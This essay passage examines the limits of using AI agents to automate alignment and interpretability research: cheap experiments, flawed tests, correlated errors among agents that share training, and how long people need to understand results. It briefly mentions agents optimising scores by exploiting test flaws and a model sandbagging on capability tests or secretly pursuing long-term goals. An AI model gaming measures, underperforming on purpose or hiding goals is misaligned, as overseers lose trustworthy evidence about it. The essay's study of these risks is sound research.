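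Some people expect training on enough tasks with checkable answers to make agents good at everything else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei for this view. Models already write well, even though nobody can define good writing precisely. The paper argues that developers can train on people's opinions of writing because those opinions are fairly reliable. Scientists' opinions about new ideas have been much less reliable.

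### Trying many ideas cheaply

If experiments take little enough time and compute, agents may not need good judgement about which concepts are promising. Carlsmith notes that researchers can observe and change a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Agents could try many ways of dividing up a network and abandon those that lead to bad predictions.

The history of physics partly supports this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* credits Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 with ending this belief. Science often corrects its mistakes like this when hypotheses are easy to test. But special relativity came 18 years after the experiments. Experiments that took less work might have revealed the problem sooner without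 making Einstein's idea any easier to find.

Rejecting bad ideas is also easier than identifying good ones. Suppose agents try 1,000 ways of decomposing a network, of which 5 are good, using a test that passes every good decomposition and 5% of the bad ones. The agents save people a great deal of work by rejecting about 945 bad decompositions, but only 5 of the roughly 55 that pass are good.

A second test with the same error rate would reduce the number of bad decompositions from about 50 to 2 or 3 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. If both tests favoured sparse directions, for example, most of the bad decompositions that passed the first would also pass the second. Agents that searched for high scores, rather than trying ideas at random, would also find more decompositions that pass because of flaws in the tests.

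The risk grows once agents design the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that agents will eventually invent their own paradigms and measures, and warns that a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all later work that optimises it. Researchers made a similar mistake when they optimised SAEs for reconstruction and sparsity scores. Agents could produce several years' worth of such work before anyone noticed the flaw.

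### A thousand agents with the same assumptions

Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share mistakes. Suppose ten papers support a new concept, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the probability is 20%. More papers that depend on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

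Agents trained on the interpretability literature have seen thousands of pages that describe features as directions, so they may start from that assumption even when asked for something new. Claude, for example, improved SAEs overnight without reconsidering what they are for.

Developers could try to make agents less alike by asking some to start from neuroscience and others from the theory of computer programs, or by leaving recent interpretability papers out of some agents' training data. If these groups independently divided the same network into similar parts, their agreement would be better evidence for that division than agreement between copies of one agent. The human reviewers would need different backgrounds too, because an agent trained to win approval from reviewers who all believe in sparse features is unlikely to propose anything else.

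### How long people would need to understand the answer

Even a correct concept is of little use to human researchers until they understand it. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that people will study the successful methods and learn from them, but leaves this out of the safety plan because it might take more than a year. In the example with 1,000 decompositions, one researcher who spent a week on each of the 55 that passed would also need just over a year. A large team could divide up that work, but understanding a single unfamiliar idea would be much harder to divide.

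*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests asking agents to condense a large body of research into a few new results. A second agent would read only these results and try to predict the original research's conclusions, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. People would have much less to read. But the score measures whether an AI system can use the results, so researchers would have to test separately whether people understand them.

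For some purposes, people may not need to understand the new concepts. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives the example of a model that does badly on a test of its abilities. A decomposition that predicts well what the model can do might help other AI systems tell whether the model did badly by accident or on purpose, even if people couldn't follow the details. The author is less hopeful about detecting a model that is secretly working towards a long-term goal. If its plans extend much further than any of the texts used to develop the decomposition, there is little reason to expect the decomposition to represent them clearly.
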